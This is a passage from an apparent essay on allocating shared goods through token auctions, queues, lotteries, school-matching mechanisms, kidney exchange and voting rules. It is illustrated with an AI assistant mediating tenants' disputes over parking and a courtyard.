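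The figure of 1.283 compares the auction with every other way of allocating the item, including ways that would require knowing exactly how much each tenant values it. Once everyone is bidding as well as they can, no alternative could make every tenant more than 1.283 times as well off in the long run. Some tenants might gain much more, but at least one would gain no more than about 28%. This is a strong result for an auction that uses no cash and doesn't require the assistant to know what anyone's evenings are worth.

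The guarantee depends on each person's values being independent of other people's and of her own past values. But tenants tend to have guests on the same public holidays, and a tenant who breaks her leg will want the space every night for two months. The guarantee is also weaker over a short period, because a tenant who runs out of credits in the first week has little time to recover.

### How food banks came to bid for food

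The best-known market of this kind is run by Feeding America, a US charity that collects donated food and passes it on to 200 member food banks. According to *Multi-Period Donation Allocation for Food Banks under Stochastic Capacity and Supply* (2026), they help around 49 million people a year.

Until 2005 the charity's headquarters decided which food bank got which food. The economist Canice Prendergast, who helped design the replacement, described the old system in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Headquarters ranked the food banks by comparing the weight of food each had received with the number of poor people in its area. It offered the next truckload to the food bank at the top of the list, which had a few hours to accept and arrange transport. If that food bank declined, headquarters tried the next one.

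The system was fair in one sense, but headquarters counted all food by weight, so it treated a pound of vegetables much like a pound of cereal. Headquarters also didn't know what the food banks already had from local donors, who supplied most of their food. Hayek thought a central office would lack this kind of local knowledge. A food bank with a warehouse full of potatoes could reach the top of the list and get an offer of more potatoes.

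A group of food bank directors and University of Chicago academics designed the alternative, a market that uses no money. One of the directors, John Arnold of Michigan, told the economists at the start that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets. According to *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024), each food bank receives "shares" based on the size of the population it serves and bids them on truckloads of food. The highest bidder gets the truckload and spends the shares it bid. Feeding America holds auctions twice each working day and redistributes the spent shares overnight, so a food bank can save for something it really wants without leaving the system short of currency.

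The directors worried most about small food banks, which might have too few shares for a whole truckload or no one with time to bid. So the group let them borrow shares without interest, and let them bid jointly and divide a load. A food bank could also ask a Feeding America employee to bid for it.

Prices can fall below zero because donors often want the charity to take everything they offer, including food that nobody is keen on, and may stop giving if it refuses. A food bank can bid a negative number of shares, down to a fixed limit, and so receive shares for taking a load that a central office would have had to persuade someone to accept.

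In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast estimated that the new pattern of allocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or about $115 million a year. He used a model to infer what food was worth to each food bank from its bids. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that a market would severely harm them. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds a year, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other changes at the charity may have contributed.

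The shares also avoided the main weakness of tokens because the food banks bid day after day on many kinds of food, so those with plenty of local produce could spend their shares on pasta. Similar gains are unlikely in a building with three identical parking spaces and no other shared goods.

The auction settles only which food bank gets a truckload. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* points out that a food bank submits a single number for each load on behalf of many people who may disagree about its contents. Someone then has to divide the food among them, and this is still done by rule. Feeding America requires its members to document a nearly equal distribution, which they typically measure by county. An assistant that bids for a household would also face the problem of dividing what it wins among the household's members.

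### Things some people would not sell

Equal tokens answer the complaint that rich people will outbid poor ones. Some philosophers think that certain markets would be wrong even so.

Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), gives four reasons to be suspicious of a market: people do not know what they are agreeing to, they are so vulnerable that others can dictate terms, the market leads to extreme harm for individuals, or it undermines the equal standing of citizens. A market in kidneys may raise several of these concerns, while an auction for parking usually raises none. But if two tenants' heating broke down in January and the assistant invited them to bid for the plumber's first visit, the colder and poorer tenant would be in the kind of vulnerable position that worries Satz.

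Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value different things in different ways, and that markets suit only some of them. A buyer does not have to explain why she wants something, and her wants count in proportion to what she will pay. This is fine for a parking space, but people who share something as members of a community owe each other reasons for what they do with it, and an auction lets them skip that discussion.

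Michael Sandel adds in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that putting a price on something can change how people see it. He cites a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents saw the fine as a fee, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Similarly, neighbours who lend each other their parking spaces as a favour might stop once the spaces have a price.

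Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. They think critics have usually identified a badly run market rather than a thing that should never be for sale. A payment that insults people in one culture may also be an ordinary gift in another. Another defense, *The Price System and Distributive Justice*, published by Libertarianism.org, concedes that allocating goods by willingness to pay is imperfect but argues that it has important advantages over other methods. Satz herself does not think a ban is always the best response to a troubling market, because it can leave desperate people with even fewer options.

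These replies are convincing for parking, but they don't fully answer Sandel's worry, which is partly a prediction about behaviour. Tenants who value the habit of lending could lose it, and the Haifa study suggests that cancelling the auction may not bring it back. The assistant can't work out from theory how its tenants would react, so it should ask them before it puts a price on something they have been sharing freely.

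### Choosing a market

An assistant that is thinking of recommending a market can go through these questions.

1. Does anyone already have a claim to the good? Settle the claim first and auction only what remains.
2. Can different people have different outcomes? If one decision will bind the whole group, a vote is usually more appropriate.
3. Would the people affected object to putting a price on it? If many would, use a draw or a waiting list.
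4. Do they differ more in how much they want it than in how much they can pay? If so, bids in money will work fairly well. If not, use tokens.
5. Will they bid on several different goods, or on the same good many times? If not, tokens will tell the assistant very little, and a lottery is simpler.
6. Where will the money go? Announce this before the bidding, and make sure that no one's share depends on her own bid.
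7. Does somebody already own the good? If not, auction it for a limited term, since later trades between neighbours will miss some of the gains.
8. Can the bidders check the result and detect collusion? If they do not fully trust the assistant, let the price rise in public.

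## Queues, lotteries and matching when money is unwelcome

Some groups don't want to put a price on what they share, and for some goods the law forbids it. They can still use a queue, a lottery or a matching system.

### What waiting costs

Yoram Barzel's *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (1974) analysed queues as a competition in which people spend time. Suppose many tenants each value a month's parking at $50 and an hour of their time at $10, and the building's assistant gives one free space to whoever is first in the lobby at nine in the morning. If one tenant plans to come at eight, another will come at seven, and so on until somebody arrives at four, since any longer wait would take time worth more than the space. The winner has then used up the full value of the space by waiting for it.

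When people value the good differently, the winners of a queue keep some of the gain. The seven tenants in the parking auction valued a space at $90, $70, $60, $50, $40, $30 and $20. If they all valued their time equally, the top three would win the three spaces by queuing in the lobby, and each would have to arrive about five hours early to beat the tenant who values a space at $50. The winners would be $70 better off in total, the same as in the auction when the landlord kept the proceeds. But the auction also raised $150 that the tenants could share, whereas nobody benefits from the fifteen hours spent waiting.

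People value their time differently, so a queue may also pick different winners. A retired tenant who values his time at $4 an hour would wait up to ten hours for a space worth $40 to him. A neighbour who values hers at $20 an hour would wait only four and a half hours for a space worth $90 to her. Some people like queues because those with little money often have more time. But the tenant who has trouble walking would find each hour in the lobby harder than her neighbours would, and the night worker might be at work.

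People also compete through speed. In the late nineteenth century, the US government let settlers claim plots of land in Oklahoma by reaching them first. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) studied more than 73,000 homestead claims from five of these rushes and one lottery. Settlers raced faster when the land was better or racing was easier, which implies that their investment in speed used up some of the value of the free land.

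### Waiting lists and refusals

Joining most waiting lists takes almost no time or money because no one has to stand in line, so everybody with some use for the good signs up. The list therefore doesn't separate a tenant who would pay $90 from one who would pay $20. The main harm is going without the good for months, which is worst for the people who need it soonest.

If the goods differ, the organiser must also decide what happens when someone refuses an offer. Suppose the tenant at the top of the list can have an open parking space now or wait about six months for a covered one. If she can refuse and keep her place, she will wait only if the covered space is worth six months without parking. Waiting then rations the better spaces, as a price would. But tenants in a hurry will tend to get the worse spaces, and a series of refusals may leave a space empty. If a refusal sends her to the bottom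 of the list, the spaces fill quickly, but tenants accept spaces that suit them badly.

Daniel Waldinger (2021) found a related trade-off in applications for public housing in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Letting applicants choose among developments produced better matches but directed less of the housing to the most disadvantaged.

### Taking turns

In a rotation, the next turn goes to whoever has gone longest without one. Groups rotate burdens as well as goods. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) examines how US foster-care agencies assign children to caseworkers. Under federal guidance, supervisors should aim for equitable caseloads, and counties commonly do so by giving each new case to the caseworker who has gone longest without one.

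Caseworkers can easily check that a rotation is fair, because they can see how many cases their colleagues get. But the rotation ignores the child's age, language and address, which all matter to caseworkers. One caseworker described a manager who knew that a baby on their caseload had died and asked before assigning them another baby. In a rotation, every caseworker eventually gets every kind of case, so two caseworkers with different preferences could usually both gain by swapping some. Highsmith proved that as the number of cases grows, the chance that a rotation produces a Pareto efficient outcome falls to zero.

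Highsmith's alternative is a token market simulated by a computer. Each caseworker reports once how much she values each kind of case. The mechanism gives everyone a budget of tokens and calculates prices at which demand for shares of future cases matches supply. It cuts the budget of any caseworker who would end up with too many cases and raises the budget of any who would end up with too few. When a case arrives, each caseworker's chance of getting it equals the share she bought.

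Caseloads are then equal only on average. The median caseworker gets about 14 cases a quarter, and the expected gap between her caseload and an equal share is at most about four cases. Highsmith proved that no mechanism can guarantee both efficiency and exact balance. An efficient mechanism that balances caseloads over the long run can't be strategy-proof either, because a caseworker could get more of her favourite cases by exaggerating her preference for them. The possible gain from lying becomes very small in a large agency with many kinds of case, but a building with twelve tenants is too small for this to apply.

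Highsmith tested the market only in simulations. Caseworkers may also prefer cases because they are easy rather than because they handle them well. An agency could check for this by combining its existing records with a one-question survey. In simulations with about twenty workers, this method correctly predicted the direction of the effect about 90% of the time. For a chore like putting out the bins, where every turn is much the same, a rotation loses little and the tenants can easily check it.

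### When software does the waiting

Waiting shows how much people want something only if it is a burden to them. An AI proxy can watch a booking page all night with almost no burden on its user. If all seven tenants had proxies, they would all apply for a space in the first second, including the tenant who would pay only $20, and whoever had the fastest software would get one.

In Great Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) charges £62 for a weekday driving test, but businesses used bots to book slots and resold them at a profit. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) announced that from 12 May 2026 it would be illegal to book a car test for someone else. The agency had already cut the number of changes allowed per booking from six to two. From 9 June, learners could move a test only to one of their three nearest centres.

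The new system depends largely on trust and monitoring. Learners have to declare that they are the person taking the test (DVSA, *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*). The agency said in *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) that it was not adding identity checks at that stage. It later reported in *New driving test booking rules* that it had blocked online booking for 1,178 licence numbers after detecting unusual activity and had suspended seven business accounts.

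Jervis (2026) reported in *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* that waits had fallen from a maximum of 24 weeks to just under 20 by October. But examiners had also carried out about 2.16 million tests over the previous year, so it is unclear how much the ban helped.

DVSA's terms forbid all bots and automated searching, with no exception for a learner's own assistant. An AI agent that looks for cancelled driving test slots could therefore get its user blocked from booking online, so an agent should read a queue's rules before joining it for anyone.

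Written applications are vulnerable too. In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six grant applications a year for each lead researcher. It had seen some researchers submit large numbers of applications, some apparently written with AI. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

*AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models workers who can buy AI output to make themselves look more skilled. As the output gets cheaper, they submit more of it and put in less effort. Their spending doesn't fall to zero, because a skilled worker needs ever more output to stand out. The workers can still gain as a group if the output is useful in itself, but they lose if it is worthless, and ten extra letters about why a tenant deserves a parking space would be close to worthless.

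The assistant can avoid these races by allowing one entry per tenant and treating everyone who enters before a deadline alike. If there are more entrants than spaces, it can draw lots.

### Broome's argument for lotteries

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, explain his argument with two patients who need the same kidney, have waited equally long and are alike in every other relevant way. If a doctor simply picks one, she overrides the other's equally strong claim to the kidney. If she draws lots, one patient still goes without, but he had a chance, which Broome called a "surrogate satisfaction" of his claim.

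Broome then thought it implausible that, if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim should deserve none. This suggests a weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of all the claims. If three tenants' needs for a space are 9, 6 and 4, and the group agrees that claims depend on need, their chances are 47%, 32% and 21%. The winner's need averages 7, compared with 6.33 if the chances are equal and 9 if the neediest tenant always wins. To discourage exaggeration, the weights must come from checkable evidence.

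David Wasserman objected in *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996) that a chance of getting something isn't a share of it. On his view, a draw between equal claims is fair because it prevents favouritism, not because it gives the losers anything. He and Broome would recommend the same draw for equal claims, but they differ over the weighted lottery, which is much harder to justify if the losers gain nothing from having had a chance.

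The philosopher Brad Hooker raised a different objection, about large differences in need. Suppose one patient will die without a medicine and another will lose a finger. A weighted lottery would sometimes give the medicine to the second patient, which Hooker thought would be very unfair. Broome accepted that other considerations can outweigh fairness, so he need not recommend a lottery in such a case. But the objection shows that a lottery is a poor way to choose between needs that are obviously very different. If the tenant who has trouble walking can prove her need, her neighbours shouldn't make her rely on luck.

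### Randomizing when the scores are uncertain

Jain and colleagues also argue for randomizing because models can make mistakes. An organisation that accepts the people a machine-learning model scores highest treats small differences between scores as real. If many organisations use similar models, the same people may be rejected everywhere. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies, for example, use the same supplier of hiring software.

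Jain and colleagues tested their proposals on Swiss records from 2003, covering 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. They used models to pick the quarter of people most likely to remain unemployed for at least a year. When they picked the people with the highest scores, 63.3% of those picked remained unemployed that long. They then gave half the places to the top eighth and held a weighted draw for the other half among the next quarter of the ranking. The figure fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

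In another version, they retrained each model 11 times on random halves of the training data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 versions got a place, and the remaining places went to a draw in which each person's chances depended on how many versions had picked them. With one type of model, the draw decided about a third of the places and reduced performance by just 0.2 points. They also simulated several organisations choosing from the same people. A lottery that lowered each organisation's accuracy by about 2% cut the share of people rejected by every organisation by more than 20%.

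These losses are small partly because the models were already inaccurate. If a score barely distinguishes between people near the cut-off, choosing among them by lottery loses very little.

A building's assistant could decide the clear cases itself and draw lots for the close ones. But it couldn't find the close ones just by asking itself the same question many times, because the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested nearly always repeated their answers, even on choices that divided people. It would do better to compare the answers of different models, or to let the tenants decide what counts as close.

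Jain and colleagues would not randomize criminal verdicts, because whether a defendant is guilty doesn't depend on how she compares with anyone else. For the same reason, the assistant in the ceiling dispute shouldn't toss a coin to decide who caused the leak.

### Why Boston parents had to play games

When the goods differ, an organiser can draw an order at random and let each person choose from what is left. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) calls this method by its usual name, random serial dictatorship. The method is strategy-proof because each person does best by taking her favourite remaining good when her turn comes.

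School systems usually need something more complicated, because they give some pupils priority at particular schools. Boston, for example, gave priority to children who lived within walking distance or had a sibling at the school. Until 2005, it filled each school's seats first with pupils who had listed that school first, then with those who had listed it second, and so on. Seats assigned in each round were final.

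Three schools, A, B and C, have one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority in the order 1, 2, 3, and school B in the order 2, 3, 1. The example assumes that all three students report their rankings truthfully under the old rule.

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, which admits student 1. Student 3 applies to B and gets the seat.
2. Student 2 applies to B. She has the highest priority there, but the seat has gone.
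3. Student 2 gets C, her last choice.

Student 2 did worse under the old rule because she ranked her choices truthfully. If she had listed B first, she would have beaten student 3 and got her second choice.

Under deferred acceptance, the common school-matching system in which schools admit pupils only provisionally, the same truthful lists produce a different result.

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, which keeps student 1 and rejects student 2. B provisionally admits student 3.
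2. Student 2 applies to B. She has higher priority than student 3, so B admits her and rejects student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 1, so she ends up at C.

Student 2 gets B without having to lie. Trying for A first cost her nothing, because B's seat was not final.

### What Boston found

In 2003 Boston's school officials asked a group of economists to show that families were gaming the system. Their paper, *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), reports that some parents understood the rule very well. A parents' group in the city's West Zone advised members who put a popular school first to put a safe one second. The city's own guide told parents they could improve their chances by considering less popular schools.

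The economists looked for a mistake they could identify without knowing what a family really wanted. If more pupils list a school first than it has seats, it fills in the first round, so listing it second is pointless. Many parents seemed to know this. The Lyndon school had 50 seats, and 151 pupils listed it first but only 45 listed it second.

Other parents did not. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed two such schools as their top two choices, and 782 of them ended up without a place. If they had deleted the second school and changed nothing else, 63 of the 782 would have got a place at another school on their lists. This number is small, but it excludes every mistake that depends on a family's true preferences.

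Under the old rule, some families listed a safe school first instead of the one they wanted most. The rule had seemed successful because so many pupils got their stated first choice. When the economists ran the same elementary-school lists through both systems, the old rule gave 77.9% of pupils the school they had listed first, and deferred acceptance gave it to 73.7%, but the higher figure doesn't mean that more pupils got the school their families wanted most.

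The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, argued that a strategy-proof system "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategize well. The School Committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005. His argument is stronger when AI agents can strategize better than most people, because under a rule like Boston's old one, families with good agents would gain at the expense of everyone else.

### Trading priorities

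Boston also considered a system called top trading cycles, which a community task force had recommended. It treats a pupil's priority at a school as something she can trade.

1. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there.
2. Following the arrows eventually leads to a loop. Every student in the loop gets the school she is pointing to and leaves, along with her seat.
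3. The remaining students and schools repeat the process.

With the lists above, this gives the same result as deferred acceptance. Now suppose student 1 prefers B to A and nothing else changes. Deferred acceptance sends student 1 to A and student 2 to B, although each would rather have the other's school. Under top trading cycles, student 1 points to B, B points to student 2, student 2 points to A, and A points to student 1, so the students trade and both get their favourite.

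Student 3 goes to C under either system, so the trade doesn't hurt her. But she wanted B and has higher priority there than student 1, who now has the seat. Deferred acceptance rules out this kind of complaint, while top trading cycles guarantees that no group of students could all gain by swapping. Both are strategy-proof, but no system can always provide the other two guarantees together.

Payzant doubted that families should be able to trade some priorities, such as the one for having a sibling at the school. *Top Trading Cycles in Large Markets* (2026) gives this concern some support. In a large market with random preferences and priorities, the people who get each item have priorities that look randomly drawn. A group that gives priority for a serious reason, such as disability, should therefore choose deferred acceptance. If its priorities only break ties, trading them is harmless.

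### Kidney exchange

Trading cycles were also used in medicine. Most countries forbid people to buy or sell kidneys, although Iran has a legal market, as Das notes. A healthy person can give a kidney to a relative, but often the two are incompatible. Suppose one patient has blood type A and her willing donor has type B, while another patient has type B and his donor has type A. Neither donor can give to their own patient, but if the donors swap, both patients may get a transplant without anyone paying for a kidney.

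In 2004 Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed organising kidney swaps with a version of top trading cycles. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that this proposal led to the New England Program for Kidney Exchange.

A central algorithm can arrange transplants that patient–donor pairs would miss on their own. Suppose four pairs are in a row, and each can swap donors only with its immediate neighbours. If the middle two pairs swap first, their patients get transplants and the outer two patients get none. An algorithm with data on all four pairs can match the first with the second and the third with the fourth, so all four patients get transplants.

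Kidney exchange avoids much of the trouble with asking people what they need. Doctors can test whether a donor and a patient are compatible, and nobody has to compare how badly two patients want a kidney to see that a swap helps both. A donor gives only if their own patient also receives a kidney. Surgeons often do a swap's operations at the same time, because nobody can legally force a donor to go ahead after their own patient has received one.

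Choices become hard again when several sets of swaps are possible and each would save different patients. Somebody then has to decide whether to maximise the number of transplants or to favour, say, patients who are especially hard to match. The algorithm can apply either rule, but it can't determine which one the hospitals should adopt.

Hospitals may keep their easy kidney matches to themselves and send only difficult pairs to the exchange. Tokens could discourage this by letting a hospital earn credit for contributing and spend it when its own patients need help. *The Power of Two in Token Systems* (Ashlagi, Kerimov and Tamuz, 2024) shows that token balances drift apart if only one randomly chosen participant can help at a time, but stay close to where they started if two can, because the exchange can ask whichever has fewer tokens. The paper's simulations with kidney exchange data suggest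 that such a system could keep hospitals cooperating.

### Four ways to give away three parking spaces

Suppose the tenants decide to give away their three spaces each month instead of auctioning them. The tenant who has trouble walking would pay $30 for a space, and the night worker would pay, say, $70. The table compares four rules. In the last column, her $30 counts as $90 because a dollar matters three times as much to her as to her neighbours.

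| Rule | Tenant who has trouble walking | Night worker | Total value | Value with her dollars tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the lobby | No space | No space | $80 | $80 |
| Equal lottery | 3 in 7 | 3 in 7 | $154 | $180 |
| One reserved space, then a lottery | Certain | 1 in 3 | $140 | $200 |
| Matching with priorities | Certain | Certain | $152 | $212 |

The line does worst. It forms before dawn, when the night worker is at work, so the spaces go to the tenants who value them at $90, $60 and $50. Each waits about four hours to keep out the tenant who values a space at $40. Subtracting the cost of their time leaves $80. If AI proxies did the waiting, that cost would disappear, but the spaces would go to the tenants with the fastest software.

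The matching rule gives first priority to the tenant who has trouble walking and second priority to the night worker, and ranks the other five by lot. When all three spaces use the same order, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both give the same result as letting the tenants choose in that order. The tenant who has trouble walking can take the space by the door, and the night worker can choose between the other two. Because the figures give every space the same value, they leave out the benefit of this choice.

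The assistant couldn't calculate the last two columns, because it doesn't know what the tenants would pay. It also can't assume that night work deserves priority. The matching rule comes out ahead here partly because the night worker values a space highly. If the night worker would pay only $20, the rule would produce less than the reserved space and a lottery. The tenants therefore have to agree on the priorities before anyone applies. The assistant can then run the draw in public and look for swaps that both sides would welcome.

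## Putting the conflict to a vote

A matching rule for parking needs one set of priorities for all the tenants, and the courtyard needs a single plan. When one outcome will bind the whole group and no standard determines what it should be, the assistant should usually suggest a vote.

A vote is a bad way to hand out the three parking spaces, because any seven tenants could agree to share them among themselves and shut out the other five.

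### Majority rule with two options

Suppose seven of the twelve tenants want to pave the courtyard for parking and five want to keep the garden. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every combination of votes and abstentions.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
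- It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if every voter reverses her vote.
- If an option is winning or tied and one voter then moves towards it, that option wins outright.

A group can have good reasons to reject one of these conditions. Requiring a two-thirds majority for paving would favour the garden, for example, but the tenants may want that protection if paving means cutting down old trees. Majority rule also ignores how much each voter cares, but it is strategy-proof because with two options nobody can gain by voting for the one she likes less. Since twelve voters can tie, the tenants should also agree beforehand on how to break a tie, so that the assistant doesn't decide the outcome itself.

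### When the voters disagree about a fact

The tenants might disagree about whether paving would flood the basement. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majorities can be very good at answering such questions. If each of three voters independently has a 70% chance of being right, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With twelve voters and a coin toss to break ties, the figure is about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

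The same arithmetic works against a badly informed group. If each of the twelve has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

A vote can still be useful when the advisers are divided. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time. When they split 8 to 6, the majority is still right 84.5% of the time. In this model, the majority's chance of being right depends only on its margin, so it is the same for a 7 to 5 split.

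Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If a neighbour is right 70% of the time and three voters all repeat what the neighbour told them, their majority is also right 70% of the time. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of correlated votes, the accuracy of a three-voter majority falls steadily from 78.4% to 70% as the voters' errors become more alike.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in tension. If all the tenants judge the drainage from the same dry summer, their opinions may be independent given that evidence, but each tenant is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but accept that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

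Jury theorems also assume that one of the two options is objectively correct. They can support a vote about flooding, but not one about whether a garden is nicer than a car park. Even on flooding, the assistant would usually do better to find a drainage engineer. A poll is most useful when the tenants have separate evidence, for instance from seeing the courtyard in different storms.

### A majority can go round in circles

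Now suppose that three tenants have to choose between a garden, parking and a playground, and rank them like this.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | Garden | Parking | Playground |
| Tenant 2 | Parking | Playground | Garden |
| Tenant 3 | Playground | Garden | Parking |

Tenants 1 and 3 prefer the garden to parking, tenants 1 and 2 prefer parking to the playground, and tenants 2 and 3 prefer the playground to the garden. So whichever option the group chooses, two of the three tenants would prefer a different one.

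Condorcet discovered this problem too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that it belongs to a much more general one. He considered rules that turn people's rankings into a single ranking for the group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for them:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
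- **Social ordering.** It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

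Arrow proved that when a finite group has more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Every rule must give up at least one, but some are easy to give up in practice. The theorem doesn't establish that the will of the people is an illusion, though some political theorists, following William Riker, have drawn that conclusion.

For example, a group may not need a rule that works for every combination of rankings. Suppose the tenants are choosing how many parking spaces to build, and each of them likes a plan less the further it is from her favourite number. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, and that a number in the middle of the tenants' favourites will beat or tie every other in a head-to-head vote. Arrow also allowed only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences.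 Rules that use scores or grades can avoid his result.

A points system shows what giving up independence means. Three tenants rank four options, and each ballot gives 3 points to the first choice, then 2, 1 and 0. Two tenants rank them garden, parking, bicycle shed, playground. The third ranks them parking, garden, bicycle shed, playground. The garden wins by 8 points to 7. If the third tenant moves the garden to the bottom of her list, it drops to 6 points and parking wins with 7. The result changes even though no tenant has changed which of the two she ranks higher.

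The third tenant gained by misreporting her ranking. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, when people may hold any ranking and at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one person is a dictator, meaning that their favourite among the possible winners always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting.

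The theorem does not imply that every election can be manipulated. The third tenant also had to know how the other two would vote. Most voters don't know this, though AI proxies may make others' votes easier to guess. Strategy-proof auctions and matching systems don't contradict the theorem, because they assume that each person cares only about what she herself gets and pays, whereas someone voting on a courtyard may rank the plans in any order.

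### Whoever writes the ballot is already deciding

The three tenants with circular preferences could hold two votes, choosing first between two options and then between the winner and the third.

- If they start with the garden and parking, the garden wins and then loses to the playground.
- If they start with parking and the playground, parking wins and then loses to the garden.
- If they start with the playground and the garden, the playground wins and then loses to parking.

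The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose any of the three results even though each vote is fair.

An agent's choice of options can also change the result when voters' preferences don't form a cycle. Of the twelve tenants, seven want parking and five want the garden. Suppose the assistant offers two parking plans, one with bicycle racks and one without, and the option with the most votes wins. If the parking supporters split four to three, the garden wins with five votes, although seven tenants prefer either parking plan to the garden.

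People who write ballots have always been able to influence the result through the options they include, but they usually had to guess how others would vote. An assistant that has read everyone's messages might predict the result of each possible ballot before choosing one. If it drafts the options, it is making part of the decision, even when it has no preferred outcome.

The assistant can give most of that power back by letting the tenants propose the options themselves and approve the counting rule before anyone states a preference. With ranked ballots, it can then compare every pair of options at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. If the majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the assistant should report this and use a tie-break that the tenants have already chosen.

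### When a majority costs the group more than it gains

Suppose the only options are to pave the courtyard or keep the garden. Each of the seven tenants who want parking would gain $20 a month from paving, and each of the other five would lose $60. Paving wins by seven votes to five. The seven gain $140 a month in total and the five lose $300, so the group is $160 a month worse off.

A **supermajority** rule is the simplest protection. If paving needs two thirds of the votes, which is eight, it fails. But the rule would also block a plan that gave seven tenants $60 each and cost the others $20 each, even though that plan would leave the group $320 better off.

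**Compensation** lets the losers bargain with the winners. The seven could not afford to compensate the five, but the five could pay the seven to drop the plan. If each of the five pays $35, each of the seven gets $25, and all twelve are better off than they would be with a car park. The five may reasonably resent paying to keep a garden they already have.

**Quadratic voting** lets people buy votes at a rising price: one vote costs $1, two cost $4, three cost $9, and so on. Suppose each tenant thinks that every vote she buys raises her side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A vote is worth $2 to someone who would gain $20, so she buys one, because a second would cost another $3. A vote is worth $6 to someone who would lose $60, so she buys three, the last of which costs $5. The garden wins by 15 votes to 7, which is the same ratio as $300 to $140.

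In general, a voter buys votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Because the price of each extra vote rises linearly, the number she buys is proportional to how much she cares. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that, under certain assumptions, the losses from quadratic voting shrink toward zero as the group grows. Twelve tenants are far from that limit, and they may disagree about how much difference one vote makes.

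The VCG mechanism would also keep the garden, and it would charge nobody, because the garden would still win by $240 to $140 if any one of its supporters were left out.

A **market over public decisions** covers several issues at once. In *Markets for Public Decision-making*, Garg, Goel and Plaut (2018) give each voter the same budget of artificial currency, which she spends to raise the probability that her side wins the issues she cares about. They found that setting one price per issue can cause losses that grow in proportion to the number of voters. They therefore set a separate price for each pair of voters who disagree about an issue, as if every pair were negotiating. The courtyard issue would have 7 × 5 = 35 such pairs. With these prices, the market maximises the product of everyone's utilities, called Nash welfare.

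If the courtyard were the only issue, every tenant would spend their whole budget on it, and paving would win with a probability of 7/12, or 58%. The market becomes useful when tenants can trade one issue for another. Suppose the building must also choose between a terrace and solar panels for the roof. The seven tenants who want paving value getting their way on the roof at 60 each, and the other five value it at 20 each. Maximising Nash welfare now gives the seven their choice of roof and lets the five keep the garden, so all twelve get their way on the issue they care about more.

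The four methods depend on different assumptions about wealth and honesty.

| Method | Wealth | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Makes no difference | With two options, nobody gains by lying |
| Compensation | The losing side must be able to pay | Tenants may pretend to want parking in order to be paid |
| Quadratic voting with money | A dollar must matter about equally to everyone | Voters must not collude, since three people can buy one vote each for $3 in total, while one person pays $9 for three |
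| Market with equal budgets | Makes no difference | Voters must report their preferences truthfully |

Garg and colleagues assume that voters report truthfully. In their setting, any mechanism that is both strategy-proof and Pareto efficient must let one voter decide everything.

I expect neighbours would find quadratic voting hard to follow for one decision about a courtyard, so the assistant could first count the votes and ask whether the losing side wants to propose a deal. A supermajority makes most sense for changes that are hard to reverse. None of these methods protects a tenant's rights, which a majority should not be able to vote away at any price.

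### How well can a proxy predict a vote?

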